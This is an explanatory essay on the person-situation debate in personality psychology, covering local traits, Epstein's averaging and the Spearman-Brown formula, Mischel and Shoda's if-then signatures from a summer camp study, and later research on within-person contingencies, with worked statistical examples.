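Doris replaced global traits with local ones, which are stable over time but tied to narrow situations. A review of his 2002 book *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Henry, who is reliably honest at work but not elsewhere. *Virtue, character and situation* gives the examples of courage when sailing in rough weather with friends and temperance at office parties. Hartshorne and May had reached a similar conclusion about children's honesty.

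Funder objects that narrow traits explain very little. If Mary is dominant at work but not at home, we can give her two traits. If at home she decides how to spend money but not what to eat, we need more traits, and there is no obvious place to stop. Saying that someone dominates business meetings because she has a tendency to dominate business meetings tells us almost nothing new. A broad trait such as extraversion lets us make riskier predictions. For example, we can predict that someone with many friends will like loud music, which could turn out to be false.

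Several philosophers replied that the experiments don't test compassion on its own. The seminarian who was late had someone waiting for him, and Milgram's participants had agreed to help with a scientific study. Webber argues that one situation can appeal to several traits at once, such as compassion and punctuality, and that behaviour depends on how strong each trait is and how strongly the situation appeals to it. On this view, a compassionate person can still fail to help. This explanation is plausible for any single experiment, but it can excuse any failure unless someone says in advance which trait should determine the behaviour.

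The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver offered a more specific explanation, based partly on a 1969 experiment in which participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with only 7 per cent of those with a stranger who ignored the noise. Sabini and Silver argued that people in such cases are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. Outside the laboratory, Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them. On average, only 3.76 of the 16.29 bystanders present intervened, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes both studies.

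Many defenders of virtue ethics accepted that most people lack the virtues. Plato and Aristotle thought so too, and an ideal can be worth pursuing even if few people reach it. This reply keeps virtue as an ideal but gives up the claim that ordinary people have virtues like honesty or compassion. By 2002 Doris was putting more weight on the practical complaint that virtue ethics has little to offer people who lack the virtues.

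Christian Miller instead argues, in work that Miller (2023) develops further, that most people have mixed traits, which are too good to count as vices and not good enough to count as virtues. Someone might want to help people in pain but also dread looking foolish, and so help when alone but not beside an unconcerned stranger. Doris could describe the same behaviour with two local traits, but the two descriptions predict different behaviour in other settings. If the dread of looking foolish belongs to a broad, mixed trait, the same person should also hesitate at work, on a train or at a family dinner whenever helping might be embarrassing, whereas a trait confined to one setting gives no reason to expect this.

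Alfano argues that the evidence most troubling for virtue theory came from studies in which smells, moods or subtle cues seemed to control behaviour without giving anyone a reason to act, and that large replication projects have failed to confirm many of these effects. Defenders of virtue theory could have pointed this out, but in his view most of them made their theories impossible to test instead. His criticism applies well to the dime study, but much less to Milgram's experiments, because an order from a scientist is a reason to act, even if a bad one, and Burger's results were close to Milgram's.

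### One observation per person

Darley and Batson observed each student once, so they couldn't know what any particular late student would have done with more time. Two different groups of students could have produced their results. In one, 10 per cent always stop for someone in trouble, 53 per cent stop only if they have time, and 37 per cent never stop. In the other, all the students are alike, and each has a 63 per cent chance of stopping with time to spare and a 10 per cent chance when late, decided afresh each time. Either way, about 63 per cent of the students with time and 10 per cent of the late ones would help.

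Students in the first group have stable dispositions. If the researchers repeated the walk a month later under the same conditions, exactly the same students would stop, while in the second group last month's helpers would be no more likely to stop than anyone else. The size of hurry's effect therefore can't show whether individuals have lasting tendencies to help. The same is true of Milgram's percentages, since he used different people in each version. Harman and Doris accepted that behaviour may be stable when a situation recurs, but argued against consistency across situations. Repeated tests of the same people, like Hartshorne and May's, are better evidence about such consistency than any of these experiments.

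Even repeated tests would need careful interpretation, because a large difference in helping rates between the two situations keeps the correlation low, as it did for the pupils who cheated under close watch. In the first group, the correlation between stopping with time to spare and stopping when late would be only 0.26, even though every student follows a fixed rule.

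## Repeated measurement and what averaging shows

In 1979 Seymour Epstein answered Mischel by arguing that psychologists had observed too little of each person's behaviour. A trait is a tendency, so it shows in what someone usually does, not in a single act. Epstein recommended observing the same people many times and averaging the results, and when he did this the correlations rose sharply. Mischel accepted that averaging had this effect but disputed what it meant. Averaging a student's behaviour over twenty lectures shows how the student usually behaves in lectures, but finding a tendency that holds across situations requires observations from other settings too, such as meals and parties.

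### The Spearman-Brown formula

Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century how averaging changes a correlation. Suppose we observe a group of people in many situations, and behaviour in any two of them correlates at *r*. We average each person's behaviour over *k* of the situations, and then over *k* others. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation between the two averages:

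*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.15, averages over five situations should correlate at about 0.47 (0.75/1.6), and averages over 20 situations at about 0.78 (3/3.85).

The formula comes from counting pairs. If the scores in each situation have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the covariance of any two situations (the average product of their scores) is *r*. The total over *k* situations has variance *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because each situation contributes 1 and each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r*. The covariance between two such totals is *k*²*r*, since each situation in one total pairs with each situation in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance and cancelling a *k* gives the formula, which also applies to averages because dividing the totals by *k* doesn't change their correlation.

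Averaging can't create consistency where there is none, because if *r* is zero, the correlation between averages is zero for any *k*. But the same people behaving in the same way can produce a correlation of 0.15, 0.47 or 0.78, depending on how many observations are averaged. A correlation between averages therefore means little unless we know that number.

Averaging also helps much less for predicting a single act. In this example, a person's average over 20 situations would correlate at about 0.34 with what they do in a 21st. Even averaging over unlimited situations would raise the correlation to only √0.15, or about 0.39, which is still within the limit of 0.30 to 0.40 that Mischel and Nisbett had put on such predictions.

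### Epstein's four studies

Epstein treated each day's behaviour like one question in a test and compared people's averages on odd-numbered days with their averages on even-numbered days. In the first of four studies that Krahe describes in *Personality and Social Psychology*, people reported their emotions for a month. For six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, the correlation between the first day and the second averaged 0.36, while the correlation between odd and even days was 0.88. Putting 0.36 and 14 days into the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.89, so the increase is almost exactly what we would expect from averaging.

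In the second study, someone who knew each participant recorded that person's impulsive and sociable behaviour for 14 days. The third covered 12 days and included measures as different as heart rate and borrowing a pencil from the tutor. In both studies, the averages became more stable as Epstein included more days. In the fourth, he compared 14-day averages with scores on standard personality questionnaires and found substantial correlations. This was the most direct reply to Mischel, who had complained that questionnaires predict little except other questionnaires. However, participants reported some of the behaviour themselves, so part of the agreement may come from people describing themselves the same way twice.

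The first study also showed that data from only two days can be misleading. Self-punishment on the first day correlated at −0.04 with self-punishment on the second, while the tendency to discharge tension correlated at 0.81. A researcher with only those figures would have called self-punishment random and tension discharge a strong trait. Over the whole month, such differences largely disappeared and the correlations were between about 0.70 and 0.90. Individuals still differed greatly in how stable they were. When Epstein calculated stability for each person separately, the figures for pleasant emotions ranged from 0.13 to 0.95.

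A student's odd and even days contain much the same lectures, meals and friends, so someone who is always cheerful with friends and always miserable in class will have the same average mood on both sets of days. Epstein therefore showed that people's average behaviour over their usual mix of situations is stable over time. He did not test cross-situational consistency, which Hartshorne and May had studied.

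### Averaging over occasions and over situations

In 1982, Mischel and his colleague Philip Peake similarly objected that averaging over occasions greatly increases temporal stability but increases cross-situational consistency much less.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 15 per cent of the variance in talkativeness comes from general differences between people, 30 per cent from stable habits that are specific to one kind of situation, and 55 per cent from chance. Two single observations will then correlate at 0.45 if they come from the same kind of situation and at 0.15 if they don't. If we average 20 observations at a time, the correlations are:

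| What we compare | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 20 lectures with 20 other lectures | 0.94 |
| 20 lectures with 20 meals | 0.31 |
| 20 different situations with 20 others | 0.78 |

Averaging over 20 lectures removes most of the chance variation but leaves each person's habits in lectures, and averaging over 20 meals likewise leaves their habits at meals. However many lectures and meals we observe, the correlation between the two averages can't rise above 15/45, or 0.33. Averaging over many different situations also removes most of the specific habits, since a person who is unusually quiet in one place may be unusually talkative in the next. Researchers could publish either the second or the third row as evidence about cross-situational consistency, and readers would draw opposite conclusions from the two.

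In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) used real data to make the comparison in the second row. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. Each time, the students reported what they were doing and how they felt, which produced 3,512 reports. Diener and Larsen then compared each student's average in one kind of situation with that student's average in a contrasting kind, such as being in conversation and being alone.

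The correlation between students' responses in company and in solitude depended heavily on the response measured. It was 0.92 for satisfaction with life, 0.58 for positive feelings, 0.29 for feeling productive and only 0.10 for feeling sociable. Chance can't easily explain the last figure, because feelings of sociability were stable within each situation, with odd and even days correlating at 0.74 for time in company and 0.75 for time alone. The students apparently had one steady level of sociability with other people and a nearly unrelated level by themselves. With only 42 students, though, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4.

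Diener and Larsen also estimated that with only one report from each situation, the correlation for positive feelings would have been about 0.10. That is probably too low, because their calculation treats all variation that doesn't carry over between situations as chance, although some of it was stable habit. The reliabilities they report imply a correlation of about 0.19, which is still small.

### People who call themselves consistent

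In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested a different explanation for low correlations. Some people may be consistent in friendliness while others aren't, because friendliness isn't a trait that applies to everyone. A study that mixes the two groups would find a low correlation overall and miss the consistent people.

Bem and Allen asked participants how much their friendliness and conscientiousness varied across situations. They also collected questionnaire answers, ratings from parents and friends, and direct observations. Krahe reports that the measures of friendliness correlated at 0.57 on average among people who said they varied little and at 0.27 among the rest. For conscientiousness, the figures were 0.36 and 0.12.

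Many of these measures were ratings, and a parent's rating already sums up years of observation, so the ratings could agree with each other even if behaviour varied widely between situations. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Zuckerman and colleagues reviewed eight studies in 1988 and found weak support at best. People's descriptions of their own consistency also change. In one study, descriptions given ten weeks apart correlated at only 0.43.

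Mischel and Peake tested the idea at Carleton College in Minnesota. They asked undergraduates which behaviours counted as conscientious, rather than deciding this themselves, and then observed 63 students for conscientiousness repeatedly during a semester, in places such as classrooms, the dormitory and the library. Students who described themselves as consistent were not significantly more consistent across situations than those who described themselves as variable, but their behaviour was more stable over time within the same kind of situation. According to Mischel and Shoda, Bem and Allen's data had the same pattern.

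Mischel and Peake concluded that people infer a broad trait from behaviour that recurs in one kind of situation. For example, a student might hand in every essay on time but return every library book late. He has plenty of evidence that he is reliable about essays, and may think of himself as a reliable person without ever comparing the two habits.

Bem, Epstein and Funder all published replies in 1983. James Conley in 1984, and Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson in 1985, reanalysed the Carleton data and found substantially more cross-situational consistency than Mischel and Peake had. These results need not conflict, because if the Carleton behaviours correlated weakly but positively, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts higher correlations between larger composites of the same behaviours. Diener and Larsen also gave reason to doubt a sharp division between stability and consistency. Across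 their 32 measures, responses most stable over time tended to be the most consistent across situations, with a correlation of 0.81.

Thomas Monson and colleagues objected to averaging itself in 1982. They pointed out that a long list of behaviours is more likely than a short one to include at least one that personality predicts well. They found that once a list contained such a behaviour, adding more didn't improve the prediction. They thought researchers should work out when a single act is predictable instead of averaging over everything.

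In their 1995 paper, Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the Carleton data and calculated each student's profile stability, the correlation between the student's patterns across situations on two separate sets of occasions. It averaged nearly 0.5 for students who saw themselves as consistent and was negligible for those who didn't. They concluded that people's sense of their own consistency has a basis in these patterns, and that psychologists had been looking for the wrong kind of consistency.

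This result is not fully independent of the 1982 finding. If a student behaves the same way whenever a situation recurs, the student's profile will usually recur too. Mischel and Peake had already found that self-described consistent students were more stable within situations, so we should expect them to have more stable profiles. The reanalysis also divides 63 students into two groups, and its hypothesis came after the data were collected.

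Better evidence now supports Bem and Allen's more basic idea that people differ in how consistent they are. In a master's thesis at Washington University in St. Louis, *Consistent Across Situations?*, Xi (2023) analysed repeated reports with a statistical model that estimates each person's variability as well as their average, and found that people differed in overall consistency. For behaviour related to extraversion and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability), people who were steady in one situation also tended to be steady in others. This was not true of agreeableness or conscientiousness. Conscientiousness, the trait studied at Carleton, is therefore a poor basis for dividing people into consistent and inconsistent groups.

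### Traits as distributions of states

*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three studies in which people rated their own states repeatedly over two to three weeks. Fleeson examined the distribution of each person's ratings instead of averaging them first.

The typical participant showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait during the study. A person's ratings varied more from moment to moment than people's averages differed from each other, and they varied as much as emotions do. Yet a person's average in one week was very close to their average in another. Fleeson gives a typical correlation of about 0.9 between these averages, which he ranks among the highest in psychology.

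The Spearman-Brown formula shows how both results can be true. If people report five times a day, a week's average contains 35 reports. Weekly averages can then correlate at 0.90 even if single reports correlate at only 0.2. As in Epstein's work, successive weeks contain similar situations, so the correlation reflects stability over time. Some of it could also come from people who habitually choose high or low numbers. To test for this, Diener and Larsen adjusted their own data for how students used the rating scale and for their wish to look good. The correlation for positive feelings between the first three weeks and the second three fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

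Later studies confirm that averages are stable, but they differ on whether people vary more within themselves than from each other. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021), average levels of trait-related experiences correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 from one week to the next. Differences between people accounted for 54 to 67 per cent of the variance in those experiences, but only 31 to 55 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Bauditz and colleagues found that differences between people accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in extraverted states and 58 per cent in agreeable ones. Whether people vary more within themselves, as Fleeson claimed, therefore depends on which states researchers measure and in whom.

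How much a person varies is itself a lasting characteristic. Among the older adults, how much a person's experiences fluctuated in one week correlated at 0.67 to 0.82 with how much they fluctuated in the next. Some of the variation depends on circumstances. Fleeson found that extraversion changed with the time of day and the number of people present. Participants who reacted more strongly to these cues had more variable extraversion overall, which would be hard to explain if the variation were just noise.

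In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) built on these findings to propose that a trait has two parts. The descriptive part is the person's distribution of states. The explanatory part is the set of mental processes that produce those states, such as goals and interpretations of events. In the descriptive sense, an extravert is someone whose states are, on average, more extraverted than most people's. The explanation might be that she expects to enjoy company, or that she often wants something she can get only by talking to people.

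Whole trait theory separates describing behaviour from explaining it, which addresses Mischel's complaint that psychologists used trait words for both. The theory uses the distribution of a person's states only as a summary and attributes the states themselves to underlying processes. The descriptive part is well supported, but the theory lacks an explanation until researchers identify those processes and show that they produce the states.

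*How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* (2025) still uses the theory's description of a trait as a distribution, and it attributes a person's departures from their average partly to mental processes and situations. As a benchmark, it gives a correlation of 0.21 between trait extraversion and a single report of extraverted behaviour. This is within the range Mischel gave for the "personality coefficient" in his book more than half a century earlier.

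The 2026 results from Bauditz and colleagues are relevant to the explanatory part. Their participants also rated the situations they were in, and those ratings changed much more from moment to moment than their states did. Lasting differences between people accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in how much duty or sociality they perceived, and no more than 25 per cent for any other feature. If people's states only followed their perceptions of the situation, lasting differences should account for a similarly small share of the variance in states, but they accounted for about half. Some other lasting influence must therefore affect states, unless the perceptions were measured with more error or people used the two sets of rating scales differently.

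Like an average, a distribution leaves out which state occurred in which situation. Someone who scores 6 for extraversion at parties and 2 in seminars has the same distribution as someone who does the reverse, if each attends parties as often as seminars. Fleeson can tell them apart only by adding information about how each responds to the situation.

### Climate and weather

Mischel and Shoda compared averaging to studying the climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, and offers clues about why they differ. But meteorologists who kept only the averages would learn little about the processes that change the weather, and would have to give up on more precise forecasts. Similarly, a psychologist who averages a person's behaviour over many situations treats the differences between situations as error, and may throw away what is most distinctive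 about the person.

In the invented example of talkativeness, a record of 20 earlier meals would correlate at about 0.65 with how much someone talks at the next meal, while an average over 20 other situations would correlate at only 0.34. The broad average would be the better predictor in a situation where we have never seen the person, still correlating at 0.34 while the record of meals would correlate at 0.22. So the broad average is more useful to an employer who has only interviewed a candidate, and the specific record is more useful to a husband wondering how his wife will take bad news.

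Funder accepts that each person's behaviour varies in its own way but doubts that the pattern is always useful. Some of the variation is error. The rest is hard to measure because it is what remains after researchers subtract the person's general level, and they still have to show that it predicts anything important. In the example, the record of meals predicts behaviour so well because stable habits specific to one situation account for 30 per cent of the variance. If they accounted for only 5 per cent, with chance making up the difference, the record of 20 meals would have a correlation of 0.41 with behaviour at the next meal, only slightly higher than the 0.34 from the broad average.

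## Observation of if-then patterns in camp and daily life

Funder's objection depends on how much of a person's variation between situations repeats when the same situations recur. Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright measured this at a children's summer camp and published the results in 1994. They were looking for what psychologists now call an if-then signature, a person's stable pattern of variation across situations, such as shouting when teased but going quiet when told off.

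### The summer camp study

The children were between 7 and 13 years old, and the camp lasted six weeks. According to Mischel and Shoda, observers watched each child closely but unobtrusively for 167 hours on average. They recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression, compliance and whining, along with the situation in which it occurred.

To decide which situations to record, the researchers first ran a preliminary study in which they asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular campers. People often qualified their descriptions with phrases such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The researchers sorted these phrases into clusters, which differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was a child or an adult counsellor.

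They then chose five situations. Three were unpleasant: a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult warned the child; or an adult gave the child "time out" from the group's activity. The other two were pleasant: a peer approached the child in a friendly way, or an adult praised the child. All five happened often and in many parts of the camp, and observers could recognise them without guessing what the child was thinking.

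Almost any child is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers compared each child with the others in the same situation. If children respond to teasing with verbal aggression 34 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, a boy who does so 50 per cent of the time scores +1. If the average after praise is 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and he is never aggressive when praised, he scores −0.5. These standardised scores form his situation-behaviour profile.

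To find out whether profiles were stable, the researchers calculated two for each child, from separate samples of occasions, and correlated them. The imaginary boy's profiles might look like this:

| Situation | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Teased by a peer | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Warned by an adult | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Given time out by an adult | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Approached in a friendly way by a peer | −1.0 | −1.5 |
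| Praised by an adult | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | +0.5 | 0 |

We subtract each column's average, which gives 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −1.0 in the first column and leaves the second unchanged. Multiplying the two figures in each row and adding the products gives 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.5 + 2.25 − 0.5 = 2.75. The squares in each column add up to 6, so we divide 2.75 by √(6 × 6) and get a profile stability of 0.46.

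Subtracting the averages removes the profile's elevation and leaves only its shape, so the boy's overall drop in aggression between the two samples doesn't affect the result. He also wouldn't get a high figure just for being more aggressive than other children everywhere. His 0.46 reflects that in both samples he was relatively aggressive when teased and relatively mild when a peer was friendly. It isn't higher mainly because two of his responses reversed. His response to time out went from above average to below, and his response to praise went from below average to above.

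The real children's average profile stabilities were:

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |

The four averages across all five situations were statistically significant. Physical aggression has no average across all five because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after praise, so there were almost no differences between children to measure in that situation.

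The right-hand column covers only the unpleasant situations. The patterns for verbal aggression and compliance were just as stable here, so children also distinguished consistently between being teased, warned and sent out. For these two behaviors, the profiles therefore reflect more than a general sensitivity to bad treatment. The averages for whining and prosocial talk were not significant in this narrower comparison. For whining, most of the stable pattern may lie in the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant events.

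### What five situations can show

Mischel and Shoda illustrate the results with two children. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when a peer was friendly. This child's profile stability was 0.89. Child 28 was most verbally aggressive when a peer was friendly and not especially so after a warning, with a profile stability of 0.49.

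A correlation over five points is very imprecise. If a child's scores were pure chance and followed a bell curve, the correlation between two profiles would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. It would reach 0.49 about one time in five, so Child 28's result is weak evidence of a signature. It would reach 0.89 only about two times in 100, but that should still happen once or twice among 70 children without signatures.

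The problem is worse with three situations. More than a quarter of children with random scores would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9, because three points often fall nearly on a straight line by chance.

The averages are much more trustworthy than the individual figures. If 50 children had random profiles, their average correlation over five situations would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so an average of 0.47 would be practically impossible. The study is therefore good evidence that some children in the group have stable patterns, but it remains uncertain which ones do.

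More observation would also have raised the figures. If each sample contained half of a child's occasions, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of about 0.64 for verbal aggression profiles based on the whole summer.

Mischel and Shoda argue that the average stability should be zero if behaviour reflects only broad traits, the general effects of situations and chance. This is true only if the trait affects standardised scores equally in every situation. Suppose general aggressiveness shows strongly after a warning and hardly after praise. In both samples, a very aggressive child would then be far above average after warnings and only slightly above average after praise, so the trait alone would produce a stable profile. Child 9 doesn't fit this explanation well, since a generally aggressive child should be at least slightly above average when a peer is friendly, but one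 child can't rule it out. A better test would check whether all the aggressive children had similarly shaped profiles, as this explanation predicts.

The sample also limits the conclusions we can draw. The camp, Wediko in New Hampshire, was a treatment programme for children with social and behavioural problems, who may have had unusually marked reactions to teasing and discipline. Everyone lived with the same peers and counsellors for six weeks, so a boy who seemed to react to teasing in general may have been reacting to one particular child who teased him. The study shows that patterns recurred over a summer in one community, but we need other evidence to know whether they would appear in adults or persist around different people.

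### Contingencies in adults

Observing hundreds of adults for 167 hours each is impractical, so researchers usually rely on repeated self-reports. In 2007 Fleeson found that people acted more extraverted in situations they saw as friendlier, and that some people responded to friendliness more strongly than others. Huang and Ryan replicated the finding in 2011.

A contingency is how strongly one person's states change with a feature of the situation. Researchers calculate it as the slope of a line. Suppose Rosa and Daniel both have an average extraversion of 4 on a seven-point scale. Rosa's extraversion rises by 0.5 for each point a situation is friendlier than usual, while Daniel's stays the same. In a situation two points friendlier than usual, we would expect Rosa to score 5 and Daniel 4. Their averages correspond to the elevation of their profiles, and their slopes describe part of the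 shape. A straight line would miss some patterns, such as when someone is talkative in moderately friendly company but overwhelmed by very friendly company.

*Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states* (Kuper, Breil and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of results on how stable these slopes are. It analyses five studies with 952 participants and 32,052 reports from everyday life. Participants rated their situations on the eight DIAMONDS scales (duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality) and their own states on the Big Five, which gives each person 40 possible contingencies.

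People differed substantially in these contingencies, but the measurements were noisy. Their average reliability was 0.47, which means a little under half of the measured variation between people was real and the rest was error. A slope is harder to measure than an average because it compares a person's behaviour across situations, and the measurements being compared each contain error. *Estimating reliability of within-person couplings in a multilevel framework* (Neubauer, Voelkle and colleagues, 2020) addresses how to estimate this kind of reliability.

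Kuper and colleagues had about 34 reports per person. If more reports reduce error at the usual rate, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 150 reports each.

Low reliability limits how strongly a contingency can correlate with anything else. Random error adds to the spread of the scores without adding to what they share with another variable, so it multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability. Even if a contingency were perfectly related to something we could measure without error, the correlation we observed would be only

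√0.47 ≈ 0.69.

A true correlation of 0.30 would similarly appear as 0.21. Kuper and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent links between contingencies and people's trait scores, average states and happiness. Error could have hidden a modest relationship, but a true correlation of 0.60 would still appear as about 0.41, so trait questionnaires probably do not measure the same thing as contingencies.

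This could support both Mischel and Funder. If contingencies are real and unrelated to traits, a trait score leaves out something lasting about the person, as Mischel claimed. But if they also have little to do with how happy someone is, they might not be worth measuring, which was Funder's concern.

Contingencies were also only moderately stable, with an average correlation of 0.43 between periods over the short term. Kuper and colleagues had already corrected this figure for measurement error, so noisy data can't explain why it is so far below 1. If someone's extraversion depended unusually strongly on their company this month, the best guess is that the strength of this dependence would be less than half as far from average next month. By contrast, people's average states correlate at about 0.9 from week to week, even without correction.

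Kuper and colleagues could summarise the links between the 40 contingencies with four groups, one made up of contingencies involving neurotic states. People whose anxiety rises sharply with one feature of a situation therefore tend to respond to other features in a recognisable pattern too. These general styles of reacting are broader than the local traits Doris proposed, but they still describe how people respond to situations rather than their average levels of behaviour.

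### Reactions to demanding work

An if-then pattern measured in one setting may not hold in another. Beckmann, Birney and colleagues tested this in *Personality dynamics at work* (2021) with 346 professionals from Australian organisations. Participants reported their states while doing set tasks in up to five three-day training sessions over two years. Many also reported on their ordinary working days for three weeks. In both settings they rated how demanding their current task was.

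People generally became more neurotic as tasks became more demanding, but changes in conscientiousness were less predictable. At the start of the training programme, the average slope for conscientiousness was only 0.057, while the standard deviation of people's slopes was about 0.15. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 35 per cent of participants became less conscientious as the tasks got harder. On ordinary working days, the average slope was 0.300 and the standard deviation about 0.19, so only about 6 per cent would have become less conscientious. During training, then, people seem to have differed in the direction of their response to pressure as well as its strength.

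People's contingencies in training correlated with their contingencies at work at 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.26 for neuroticism. If the reliability of both measurements was close to the 0.47 that Kuper and colleagues found, even people who reacted identically in the two settings would have shown a correlation of only 0.47. The real agreement is therefore probably higher than 0.34 and 0.26.

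The average correlations between training sessions were only 0.17 for conscientiousness and 0.29 for neuroticism. Participants gave about 19 reports in total during training, so each session had only a few reports for calculating a slope. The low correlations are therefore poor evidence that people's reactions changed over the two years.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked whether some people are generally more responsive than others. The contingencies for conscientiousness and neuroticism correlated at 0.01 on working days and −0.23 in training, so someone whose effort depends heavily on the task is not especially likely to become anxious when the task is hard. People with higher trait neuroticism did react more anxiously to demanding tasks, which was one of the clearer links between a contingency and the corresponding trait.

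A different method tests whether people's states are consistent across situations beyond what their traits predict. *Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations* (Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who is always first on the dance floor at conference dinners, which may just reflect a general fondness for dancing. The researchers therefore used people's trait scores to predict their states in two situations, subtracted the predictions, and correlated what remained. In the dancing example, this would test whether people who dance more than predicted at one conference dinner also tend to do so at the next.

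In four studies with 671 participants, Horstmann and colleagues found that people's departures from their trait scores were consistent across equivalent situations, and that the degree of consistency depended on how equivalent the situations were. Questionnaires measure traits imperfectly, so these departures still contain part of the trait, which could produce some consistency. But that part should carry over to different situations too, so it doesn't easily explain why the similarity of the situations matters. The studies also found that people who were consistent in one trait were only slightly more likely to be consistent in another.

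### Giving everyone the same situations

In daily life, people differ both in the situations they meet and in how they respond, and these differences are easy to confuse. Bauditz and colleagues found that when people felt a stronger sense of duty, they were more conscientious during work but less conscientious during relaxation.

Two women who both follow this rule exactly will have contingencies with opposite signs if one answers most of her surveys at work and the other answers most of hers on the sofa. A researcher who didn't record the activity would conclude that they have different personalities. Bauditz and colleagues found that a person's company, location or activity accounted for at most about 11 per cent of the differences between people's slopes, but the categories were broad and another feature of the situation might have explained more.

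Bauditz and colleagues also studied 186 students under more controlled conditions, in small online groups of strangers that met for six weekly discussions. Each group had the same prompts and a trained assistant. A model with a separate slope for each person fitted best for 28 of the 40 combinations of situation feature and state. Most of the exceptions involved adversity, mating or deception, which participants rarely perceived in these discussions. In 72,211 reports from the everyday lives of 1,596 people, separate slopes improved the model for all 45 combinations, which included a ninth feature, how typical the situation was. These comparisons show that people differ in their reactions, but a sample as large as the everyday one can detect differences too small to matter.

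Standardised pictures and videos give even more control. In *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions* (2024), Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues showed 62 pictures or 62 first-person videos of situations to participants in two online studies, with 622 and 818 people. They separated four ways in which a person's reaction can depend on the situation:

| What varies | Example | Result |
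|---|---|---|
| Any personal reaction to particular situations | Ana is unusually cheerful in response to the beach picture | Large |
| The link between a situation's features and one person's states | Ana's cheerfulness depends heavily on how sociable the situation is | Sizeable |
| The link between a trait and states in different situations | Extraversion predicts talkativeness better at a party than in a library | Smaller but consistent |
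| A named trait combined with a named feature | Neurotic people react more strongly to negativity | Very small, and only sometimes significant |

The broadest category is the easiest to overestimate, because a personal reaction to a picture cannot be distinguished from a careless answer if someone responds to the picture only once. Contingencies are harder to overestimate because each one combines a person's responses to many pictures.

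The very small effects in the last row suggest that signatures are hard to predict from a questionnaire. Kuper and colleagues found that combinations of a trait and a situation, such as neuroticism and criticism, explained little of the difference in people's reactions. People clearly differed in how they reacted, but the researchers had difficulty explaining why. For now, the best way to learn someone's signature is to observe that person repeatedly.

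Experiments can also show that a particular feature of a situation causes the change in behaviour. *Modeling the mind* recommends varying one feature across many situations for each person, then calculating a separate slope for that person. A man may be irritable whenever he is with his boss because their meetings always come at the end of the day. An experimenter who varied the company and the time separately could tell which one affected him. Experiments lose some realism, however, since an if-then pattern in a laboratory task may have little to do with how someone treats their family.

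### The problem of self-report

In most research on contingencies, the same person describes both the situation and their response to it. Mood can affect both answers. On a good day, a woman may rate a meeting as more positive and herself as more sociable, even if an observer would have noticed nothing unusual about either. If mood affects some people's ratings more than others', their measured contingencies will differ too. A stable contingency could therefore partly reflect a consistent way of answering questionnaires.

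There is some evidence for this concern. Bauditz and colleagues cite earlier work in which several links between perceived situations and states weakened or disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's current mood. They also describe a study in which participants' own perceptions of a situation predicted their states better than ratings by someone else who was present. This could mean that people respond to what a situation means to them, as Mischel believed, but we would expect the same result if a shared bias affected how participants rated both the situation and their own state.

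The camp study avoided this problem because observers recorded both the teasing and the response. Standardised pictures avoid part of it because everyone responds to the same material, but people still report their own reactions, and they may not act at a tense dinner the way they say they would.

*Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (2025) explains one existing statistical method for combining several kinds of measurement, using behaviour online and offline as an example. The model estimates how much each person's usual level of a trait, such as boldness, differs between the two settings. If the average difference is zero but people vary widely around it, some are bolder online and others are bolder face to face. Measuring the difference in more than one way can show whether it depends on who did the rating.

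Data of this kind on individual contingencies are still scarce. Bauditz and colleagues (2026) compared laboratory discussions with daily life, but relied on self-reports in both settings. In *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project that began in 2024, Kuper describes earlier research as almost entirely limited to one method. The project aims to study 525 people in three ways: 18 days of reports from everyday life, 40 videos, and 20 staged laboratory encounters with trained actors. If the same people are unusually sensitive to competition in all three, their contingencies will be much harder to attribute to rating habits.

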